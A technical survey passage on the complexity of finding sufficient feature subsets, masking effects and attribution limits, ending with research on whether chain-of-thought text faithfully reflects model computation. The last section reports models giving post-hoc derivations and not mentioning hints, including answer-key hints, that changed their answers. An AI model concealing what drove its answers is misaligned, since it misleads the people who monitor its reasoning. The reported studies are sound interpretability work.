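| Find a minimum one | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nearly all computer scientists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

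Finding a smallest sufficient subset is easy for linear models because their features don't interact. Suppose an alarm sounds when 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and all four switches are on. Holding a subset on guarantees a score equal to the sum of its weights, so the best subset of any given size consists of the largest weights. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore {a, b}, with a guaranteed score of 7. Deletion finds it if it tries removing the features with the smallest weights first. If it tries removing a first, it returns {b, c, d}, which is subset-minimal but has one more feature than {a, b}.

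To check a subset in a decision tree, one follows every branch that agrees with the selected features and sees whether all the leaves reached give the same prediction. Finding the minimum subset is harder because it requires ruling out every leaf with a different prediction using as few features as possible, and one feature may rule out several leaves. Barceló and colleagues proved that this covering problem is NP-complete, as many such problems are.

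Checking whether a subset of features is sufficient for a neural network's prediction is in coNP, because a single counterexample disproves sufficiency and one run of the network confirms the counterexample. The check is also as hard as any problem in coNP, because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. A neuron that computes 1 − x acts as NOT, and one that computes x + y − 1, with negative results set to zero, acts as AND, so a network can encode any Boolean formula. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is harder still, because even checking that a candidate subset is sufficient is coNP-complete.

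Barceló and colleagues propose complexity as a formal measure of interpretability, and by this measure linear models and trees are more interpretable than networks. They don't claim it is the right measure, and a later result gives some reason to doubt that it is. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by majority vote among the k training examples most similar to the input, which most people would find easy to understand. But according to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), if similarity is the number of matching binary features, finding a minimum sufficient subset is NP-complete for k = 1 and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for k = 3, and the problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a neural network.

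Looking only for small explanations doesn't help much. An image with 64 patches has about 489 trillion subsets of 16 patches. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider that finding a small explanation is "W[2]-hard" in its size k. In effect, any algorithm probably needs a running time whose exponent grows with k, as trying all the subsets does. The proof covers even monotone networks, in which switching a feature on never lowers the output. Checking a subset in such a network takes a single run, with every free feature set to its worst value, so the only difficulty is choosing the subset.

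### What a worst-case result implies

All of these results are about the worst case. Unless the classes coincide, no algorithm is fast on every network as networks grow. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, so a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) make this point about their own theorems in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, and note that people routinely solve many NP-hard problems. They take the results as strong evidence that anything better than a heuristic needs further restrictions on the problem. They report that their own heuristic, in the companion paper *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), found smaller subsets than comparable methods on several image tasks, but it has no guarantee.

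Hardness results are useful for checking claims. If someone offers a tool that finds minimum explanations quickly for any neural network, either the tool sometimes fails or the claim has an unstated restriction. But showing that a problem can be solved in polynomial time doesn't guarantee a practical tool, because the algorithm may still be too slow to use.

### Allowing exceptions

A subset S is δ-sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

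Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. In words, one holds the selected features at their actual values, draws the others at random, and requires the prediction to hold with probability at least δ. That probability is the subset's precision. With δ = 1 and finitely many possible inputs, this is ordinary sufficiency. The stability rate is a close relative that samples only additions of real features, whereas here a free feature can take values that appear nowhere in the input.

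Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, argue that ordinary sufficiency is too strict for images. An attacker can often change a prediction by placing a small pattern almost anywhere in the picture. A sufficient subset must fix enough pixels to leave no room for such a pattern, so it covers much of the image even when the object is small.

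The difference can be large. Suppose a rule with 20 switches outputs 1 when the first switch is on, unless exactly one of the other 19 is off. When all 20 are on, turning off any single switch changes the output, so the only sufficient subset is the whole input. But if the first switch stays on and the others are set at random, exactly one of them is off in 19 of the 524,288 possible settings. The first switch alone therefore has a precision of 99.996 per cent, and most people would probably prefer it as an explanation.

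A weakness of the relaxation is that precision depends on how common the prediction is. If a classifier answers "healthy" on 95 per cent of random inputs, the empty set is 0.95-sufficient for every "healthy" prediction. A δ-sufficient subset therefore explains a prediction only if δ is well above the prediction's overall frequency.

### The hardness results

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient subset with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities meet some condition, and NP^PP is what NP becomes if any PP question can be answered in a single step. Here, the NP part corresponds to choosing a subset, and the PP part to counting how often that subset preserves the prediction.

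Sampling removes nearly all of the counting if the user accepts either answer for subsets with a precision between δ − γ and δ. Wäldchen and colleagues show in their 2019 preprint that one can then test a subset by drawing 2 ln(3)/γ² random inputs and accepting it if the prediction holds on a share of at least δ − γ/2. For γ = 0.1, this takes 220 runs of the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test is wrong at most a third of the time, and a majority vote over repeated tests makes errors as rare as desired.

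Choosing the subset remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of d^(1−α) of the minimum size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. For α = 0.1 and 10,000 features, that factor is about 4,000. Returning every feature is already within a factor of d, so the theorem leaves almost no room for a useful guarantee on large inputs.

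The proof reduces satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true, to an explanation problem. Wäldchen and colleagues build a function that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every bit in a very long row is 1. They replace each variable in the formula with a group of bits, and the variable counts as true only if every bit in its group is 1. The input sets every bit to 1, so the function outputs 1.

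A group left random almost certainly has at least one switch off, which turns the whole group off. A selected group is on. If some setting solves the puzzle, selecting the groups that should be on gives a fairly small subset that produces a 1 with high probability. If no setting solves it, only the long row can produce a 1, so the subset must include nearly the whole row. An algorithm with the forbidden guarantee could tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle. A trained image classifier seems unlikely to contain such a construction.

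Simpler models help less than one would hope. For decision trees, the precision is easy to compute exactly by summing over leaves, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem drops to NP. But Kozachinskiy proved in 2023 that the minimum is as hard to approximate for trees as for networks. For linear models, computing the precision exactly is as hard as the hardest counting problems, according to Barceló and colleagues, so trees are easier for this task. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that the earlier hardness results do not rule out efficient approximation for linear models. The 2026 paper on linear explanations replaces the subset with a condition on a weighted sum of the features, so neither the hardness proofs nor the fast algorithms for subsets automatically carry over.

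### When fixing more features lowers the precision

Every superset of a sufficient subset is sufficient, which is why a single pass of deletion is enough. This fails for δ-sufficiency. In the original four-feature alarm, h = a AND b AND NOT (c AND NOT d), all features are on. If the free features are uniform random bits, the precisions are:

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1 |
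| a, b, d | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1/2 |
| a, b | 3/4 |
| a, d | 1/2 |
| b, d | 1/2 |

Adding c to {a, b} lowers the precision because c is a veto. When c is random, the veto is off half the time, but when c is fixed at "on", only d can cancel it.

Suppose δ is 0.7 and the deletion pass tests d first. Without d the precision is 1/2, so d stays. The pass then drops c without lowering the precision, and keeps a and b because dropping either would reduce the precision to 1/2. It ends at {a, b, d}, although the smaller set {a, b} also qualifies, with a precision of 3/4.

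As with stability at a fixed radius, repeating the pass does not always produce a minimal subset. One counterexample is a rule with four features p, q, r and s, all on in the input being explained. If p and q are both on, the rule outputs 1 when r or s is on. If exactly one of p and q is on, it outputs the value of r. If both are off, it outputs 1. The subset {p, q} has a precision of 75 per cent, {p} and {q} have 62.5 per cent each, and the empty set has 68.75 per cent. At δ = 0.65, a pass that tests r and s first stops at {p, q}, and further passes cannot shrink it, because removing either feature alone lowers the precision below δ, even though removing both keeps it above. Confirming that a subset is minimal may therefore require checking every smaller subset inside it.

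*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient subset is NP-hard even for decision trees with uniform random features, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. For ordinary sufficiency, the same task is easy. A user who relaxes the guarantee to get a smaller explanation therefore loses the easy way to prove that nothing in it is superfluous.

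Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears when one explains the model as a whole. The global precision of S is the probability that the model gives the same prediction for a random input and a second random input that agrees with it on S. For the alarm, adding c to {a, b} raises the global precision from 29/32 to 30/32, although it lowered the precision for the all-ones input. Fixing c lowers the precision when c is on but raises it by more when c is off, because the veto is then certainly absent. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers the global precision, so deletion works again. If the random inputs come from a fixed dataset, deletion takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

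They also prove that a greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the minimum for a fixed dataset, whereas for a single prediction no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP. The greedy algorithm's guarantee assumes that the features are independent, which is seldom true of real data. A global subset also shows only which attributes a loan model generally uses, not which of them were enough to reject a particular applicant.

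### Trading guarantees for speed

No method can have every desired property for single predictions, so practical methods differ in which ones they give up. Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) searches quickly for feature subsets with high precision. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) prove stronger guarantees in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, but these hold only for most inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) instead trains the network to produce its own explanations.

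| Method | Size | Precision | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | measured only | estimated by sampling | measured only |
| Blanc and colleagues | proved for most random inputs | proved for most random inputs | proved to be polynomial |
| Self-explaining network | measured only | measured only | explanation comes with the prediction |

Anchors draws random inputs from the neighbourhood of x and looks for the subset of features with the greatest coverage, the share of those inputs that agree with x on the subset. With uniform random bits, the greatest coverage means the fewest features. The search is greedy, and Blanc and colleagues note that it can return nearly the whole input when two features would be enough. For example, suppose an input has 100 features and a rule outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is on. Fixing either of the two alone leaves the precision at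 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. A search that adds one feature at a time by precision therefore can't tell these two from the rest until it has picked one of them, and if it breaks ties at random, it selects about 35 features on average.

The algorithm from Blanc and colleagues instead adds the feature whose value, once known, makes the output least sensitive to small random changes in the others. In the example, knowing one of the two relevant features leaves only one that can disturb the output, so both stand out immediately. The selected features form a path through a decision tree that approximates the model. The whole tree may be too large to build, since one of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but the algorithm only needs the 30 features on one path.

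Once such a tree exists, the proof is short. All inputs that agree with x on the features along its path reach the same leaf, so the tree gives them the same prediction. The model can differ from that prediction only where the tree approximates it poorly, which is rare for most x because the tree is accurate overall. The algorithm finally checks the precision by sampling and returns nothing if the check fails. The bound on the size is polynomial in the average size of a minimum sufficient subset across all inputs, the inverse of the permitted error, and the inverse of the share of inputs on which the method may fail. It doesn't depend on the total number of features.

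This is consistent with the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and compares the size of its subsets with the model's average minimum rather than the minimum for x. But "most inputs" means most uniformly random strings of bits. As images, nearly all of these look like static, so the method could fail on every real photograph without violating the theorem. The bound is also uninformative if the average minimum is a large share of the input, since the polynomial then exceeds the number of features.

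The self-explaining network outputs a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features that score above a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice. In the second pass, only the selected features keep their values, and the rest get different values. The training objective rewards a correct prediction, agreement between the two passes, and a small explanation. Without the reward for a small explanation, the network could make the two passes agree by selecting every feature.

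Training makes small, sufficient subsets likely, but it doesn't prove sufficiency or minimality for any new input. It also can't be used to explain a model that is already in use, only a new one trained for the purpose. If the replacement values are easy to recognise, such as zeros, the network might learn to encode the class in its choice of features. The two passes would then agree because of which features were chosen, not because of their values.

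Precision is easier to check afterwards than minimality. Whichever method produced a subset, a user can estimate its precision from new random inputs, with the same sample sizes as for the stability rate. The inputs have to be new because a search tends to favour subsets that happened to score well on the ones it used. Minimality has no comparable test, because finding that a thousand smaller subsets fail is little evidence about the trillions left untried.

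## Proven limits of attributions, and the effect of masking

Most certificates describe how a model behaves on altered inputs, usually ones with some features masked. A correct certificate can still mislead if the model is reacting to the masking itself.

### How models react to blanks

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this reaction by removing patches from ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50 with a small Vision Transformer. ResNet-50 needs a complete image, so they replaced the removed patches with black ones. The transformer treats an image as a set of patches and can run without some of them. When they removed parts of a flatworm photograph, the ResNet classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. The transformer classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

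Across many photographs, random black patches pushed the ResNet towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions were unrelated to the subject. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so lost information is unlikely to be the main cause. A ResNet trained on images with half the patches missing kept its predictions through much more masking, which supports this and shows that the architecture can handle partial images if trained on them.

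The problem also affects attribution methods that work by removing features. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different baseline colours, and the ResNet's top features agreed across colours hardly more than randomly selected features would. Removing those top features also changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. For the transformer, with removed patches dropped from the input, removing LIME's top features changed predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

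Xue et al. and Jin et al. set removed features to zero, but neither proof depends on that choice. Sampling requires only that the model give a prediction for each mask, and smoothing requires only that two masks with the same visible patches lead to the same output. A transformer that drops hidden patches meets both conditions, so one could certify it either way without choosing a baseline value.

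### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

If blacking out a patch of an image changes a model's prediction, then blacking it out caused the change, whatever the training data looked like. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this but argue that testing a model on unfamiliar inputs conflicts with what readers expect an explanation to show, which is what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, a prediction depends far more on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers that initialised the network.

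Their example is a language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a placeholder symbol and compares the two scores. But the placeholder never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so its score is largely arbitrary.

### Three ways to fill the gap

With a zero baseline, a certificate describes how the model reacts to blacked-out patches. Suppose a classifier labels every heavily blackened image "crossword puzzle". For a photograph of a real crossword puzzle, the empty subset is then consistent, stable under small additions and as small as possible. The certificate is true, but it does not show how the model recognises crosswords. For a photograph of a flatworm, a patch may have to stay in the subset only because blacking it out would tip the prediction towards a crossword puzzle.

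When removed words are replaced with sampled ones, a certificate describes how often the prediction holds across plausible alternatives. But the replacements can introduce new evidence. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words from a text. Averaging over words suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the best method. The best methods used the placeholder symbol or blocked the model's attention to the removed words. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the altered texts are, which seems wrong for suggested words. Replacing "great" with "dull" in a film review produces a familiar sentence but changes its correct label.

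Sampling replacements that fit the visible features can also lead to certifying a feature the model never uses. Suppose features a and b are always equal in the data, and the model outputs b. If a is 1, every sampled b is also 1, so {a} fixes the prediction and no smaller set does. The set {a} would therefore be certified as sufficient and minimal, although the output depends only on b. A zero baseline would expose the mistake, because setting b to zero changes the output.

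The remaining option is to train the model on masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps the original label but has 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. In a separate comparison, it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

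This training also gives masked predictions a clear meaning. Because words are removed at random and the label stays the same, the model does best by estimating how likely each class is given the visible words. A stability certificate then means that the model's best guess from the selected words does not change when more words are added, which is close to what users probably take it to mean. This interpretation holds only for the retrained model, and Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that the random initialisation no longer matters.

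### Input reduction

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how strange a small consistent subset can look. It introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence in its original prediction, and stops when any further deletion would change that prediction. In the paper's best-known example, a reading-comprehension model receives the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and a passage that contains the answer. Reduction leaves only the word "did" from the question, but the model gives the same answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced texts from other tasks were similarly short and meaningless to people.

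One reading is that minimality is a poor aim, because nobody would accept "did" as the reason for the answer, and a search that keeps deleting words will tend to end on inputs where the model behaves oddly. Another is that the search correctly exposed a defect in the model, since a good model would not be confident of its answer given only "did". Feng and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They attribute the problem to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, and they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Afterwards, reduction stopped at longer and more sensible texts, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

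Hase and colleagues provide some further evidence that training matters. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they searched at random for small subsets of words that keep the model's confidence high. The ordinary model was on average 1.5 points more confident on these subsets than on the full text. After training on masked inputs, it was 15 points less confident. This difference changed little on the other datasets, so unfamiliar inputs cannot fully explain why small subsets can keep confidence high.

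Both readings seem partly right. The model does answer confidently from "did" alone, and knowing this is useful to whoever has to fix the model. But it doesn't explain the answer to the full question, because input reduction preserves only consistency. The subset {"did"} is not sufficient, since the answer would change if someone replaced the other words with a question about Tesla's birthplace. Asking for the smallest subset does the most harm when the subset only has to satisfy a weak property.

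### What the scores cannot reveal

Better masking would not remove every limit on attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer from the scores alone about how the model responds to a change in one feature. For example, a user might want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

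The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

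Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is reliably better than guessing. If a rule is right with probability at least p for every model where more income helps, then for some model where more income hurts, it is right with probability at most 1 − p, which is no better than guessing "helps" with probability p without looking at the scores.

To see why, let the applicant's income be 1 and the baseline income 0. Model A outputs the income itself. Model B rises from 0 at income 0 to 1.2 at income 0.8, then falls by one unit for each further unit of income. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. But earning slightly more raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The general proof likewise shapes the function between the baseline and the range of interest to produce any desired score, then uses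 linearity to extend the construction to models with many features.

The gradient at the applicant's income is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it would distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, but that complete and linear methods can fail to, because their scores also depend on the distant baseline.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how common models like B are. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance.

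The scores probably failed to predict the direction of change partly because, in the experiments, a high score counted as a prediction that raising the feature raises the output. For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight multiplied by its distance above the baseline, so the score has the opposite sign to the weight when the value is below the baseline. When the baseline is the average input, roughly half the values fall below it. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum of each feature as its baseline. A careful user could correct the signs, so the experiments may overstate how uninformative the scores are in practice. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every way of interpreting the scores.

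### Why certificates are a different kind of claim

Stability and sufficiency certificates do not conflict with this theorem, because nobody infers them from the scores. SHAP may suggest which subset to examine, but the certificate comes from running or analysing the model on the inputs that the certificate describes. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model until the answer is clear. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 5 per cent change to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For a model with Lipschitz constant 1, about 20,000 queries detect such an effect with over 90 per cent probability and produce no false positives.

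A certificate proves one specific property and doesn't settle other questions about the model. Models A and B agree at income 0 and at income 1, so with a zero baseline they share every certificate that depends only on masking. The applicant can't use any such certificate to decide whether to earn more. A sufficient subset that excludes income is more informative because its guarantee holds for every income in the domain, but income may still matter once one of the selected features changes.

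### Interactions and groups of features

Scores can also fail to predict the effect of masking. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the scores of any set of removed features add up to the resulting drop in output. For the rule "a AND b" with both features on, removing a, b or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. To match all three drops, each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1, which is impossible. For any choice of scores, the errors over the three removals total at least 1.

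You and colleagues generalise this to the product of d features, which is 1 only if all of them are on. They express the smallest possible total error as a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve, and compute it for up to 20 features. From the results, they conjecture that the total grows exponentially. One can confirm this by hand for even d. The best choice is to give every feature a score of 2/d, and the total error is then the number of ways to choose d/2 features out of d, minus 1. That is 5 for four features and 184,755 for twenty. They find similar growth when adding features instead of removing them, for a sum of two products that share some features. The errors in these examples come from how the function combines the features and would arise whatever the data looked like, although You and colleagues describe the features as correlated.

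The total error grows because the number of possible removals doubles with each added feature. The average error per removal falls, from 0.31 with four features to 0.18 with twenty. For additions, the average error is tiny. With 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 possible additions, since almost all of them leave both products at zero. The scores fail only on the few additions that complete a product, but those are the ones a user would most want to know about.

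The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues requires a rich class of possible models, but the models that fool the user can be as simple as A and B. You and colleagues undersell it when they describe it as a theorem about very complex models and consider their own result more surprising. The more important difference is that You and colleagues also offer a remedy, scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

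The alarm rule's polynomial, ab − abc + abcd, is already a sum over groups of features. The groups {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d} contribute 1, −1 and 1, and the output on any masked input is the sum of the contributions from the fully visible groups. You et al. prove that any polynomial needs at most one group per term to predict the effect of every feature addition and removal without error.

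But the theorem does not guarantee a short explanation. A neural network's output may have as many terms as there are subsets of features. For the product of d features, the single group that achieves zero error is the whole input, so the user learns only that all the features matter together.

Their system, also called Sum-of-Parts, therefore learns a limited number of groups for each input. One trained module produces up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing, unchanged classifier makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other features set to zero. A second trained module gives each group a weight, often zero. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions, so a user can see exactly how much each group contributed.

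On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, this model misclassified 26.7 per cent of images. The next-best method that builds predictions from groups of features misclassified 30.6 per cent, using the top fifth of features by SHAP score as its only group. The original classifier, which uses the whole image, misclassified 9.7 per cent. Some of the gap may again come from the classifier's reaction to blanks, since it is unchanged but receives images with four fifths of their patches set to zero.

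You and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the final sum, but they do not explain the classifier's computation within each group. The modules that choose and weight the groups also have access to the whole image, so a patch outside every group can still influence the prediction by changing which groups the first module proposes. You and colleagues checked for one form of this by training a separate network to predict the class from the shapes of the groups alone. It did no better than chance, so the shapes probably do not encode the class, but patches outside the groups could still affect the prediction in subtler ways.

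## What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

A feature attribution may select the wrong features, but they are all part of the input, and anyone can test the selection by hiding the other features and running the model again. A chain of thought is new text, so it can leave out something that influenced the answer or describe a computation the model never performed.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases, which researchers discovered by tracing activity inside the models. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size alongside ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. In the other case, a trigonometry problem included a remark that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4, chose a cosine value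 of 0.8 because it would lead to that answer, and presented the result as a derivation.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and 21.7 per cent, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation.

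### Four criteria

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful if it gives a correct, simplified account of the model's computation that identifies the important causes and how they relate. They divide this definition into four criteria, some of which resemble properties of selected feature subsets.

| Criterion | Requirement | Nearest property of a subset |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Altering a step, for example by negating it, changes the answer | Minimality |
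| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | Consistency, loosely |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | Sufficiency |
| Soundness | The steps are correct by the standards of logic, law or the field concerned | None |

Causal relevance resembles minimality because both rule out superfluous parts, and both have trouble with redundancy. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about the square root of 144, possibly because it also remembers the answer. Similarly, when all four features are on in the rule (a AND b) OR (c AND d), turning off any one of them doesn't change the output. A step can therefore fail the test for causal relevance because the model had another way to reach the answer.

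Completeness resembles sufficiency because if the text includes every critical cause, holding those causes fixed should determine the answer. But sufficiency is weaker, since the subset {a, b} is sufficient for that rule even though it omits c and d. It is also more precise, since every claim of sufficiency comes with a stated domain, whereas Barez and colleagues do not say how much influence makes a cause critical. They also accept that a chain may omit much of the internal computation.

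*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the closest equivalent of consistency, a 2023 test by Atanasova and colleagues that turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checks that the model gives the same answer. Causal dependence requires that the text helped to produce the answer. A good justification written for an answer that was already fixed would pass the consistency test without meeting this requirement. The requirement doesn't apply to a list of image patches, because nobody supposes that the list produced the prediction.

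Soundness has no counterpart in feature attribution, since a set of patches cannot be invalid. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly, but then contradict this by calling all four criteria jointly necessary. The first position is better. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, miscalculates the third side as 16 and answers 33. Its chain is unsound but may accurately record the mistake. If it writes 16 but uses 13 in the sum without comment and gets the correct answer of 30, the chain no longer explains the answer. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction.

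### Planting a cause

Completeness is hard to test because nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's answer. The hint test addresses this by adding a known cause. The researcher records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a complete chain of thought would mention the cue. The test excludes cases where the model does not switch.

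Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

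*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions about academic subjects. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer to the one the hint favoured. Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, keyword rules accepted any chain of thought that referred to the hint, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

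| The hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
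| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two scoring methods disagree most about chains that mention the professor's opinion. A chain can mention the opinion and then claim to reach the same answer independently. The keyword rules accept such a chain, but a judge looking for dependence does not. The choice of scorer also affects comparisons between models. By Claude's judgement, the rates range from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young describes the ranking as stable across the two.

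DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with Claude as the judge, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in the meantime, so we can't tell from the two figures whether models are starting to acknowledge hints more often.

Some of the switches may also be due to chance. In a sixth condition, which only reordered the options, models moved to the target answer 186 times. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5.

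Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final reply to the user. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the replies, which he interprets as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to select one option, and a brief reply includes little else. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will miss most of the acknowledgements.

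### Noticing a hint and using it

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, varied both the instructions and the hints in 9,154 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. With an ordinary request to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7 per cent. This is much lower than Young's figures but not comparable with them, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. Leaving out a hint that had no influence on the answer does not make a chain of thought incomplete.

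Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta asked them afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4 per cent of the ordinary trials, and he concludes that they had noticed the hints but chosen not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint when asked even if the hint hadn't affected its first answer.

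Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the acknowledgement rate to 100 per cent. But the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The scoring may exaggerate both rates because Mehta detected acknowledgements by keywords such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply like "I noticed no hints" could count as reporting one.

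### Does silence make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. These models are transformers, which compute many things in parallel, so any short text about that computation must leave something out. They repeated the test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80 per cent of the chains behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. They then looked for signs that these chains still reflected the models' reasoning.

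Zaman and Srivastava found that replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, a sign that the text influenced the answer. They also drew 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains leading to the hinted answer mentions the hint. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this probability rises with k and approaches 0.9 at k = 16. They take this increase as evidence that the model's reasoning involves the hint even when a particular chain omits it.

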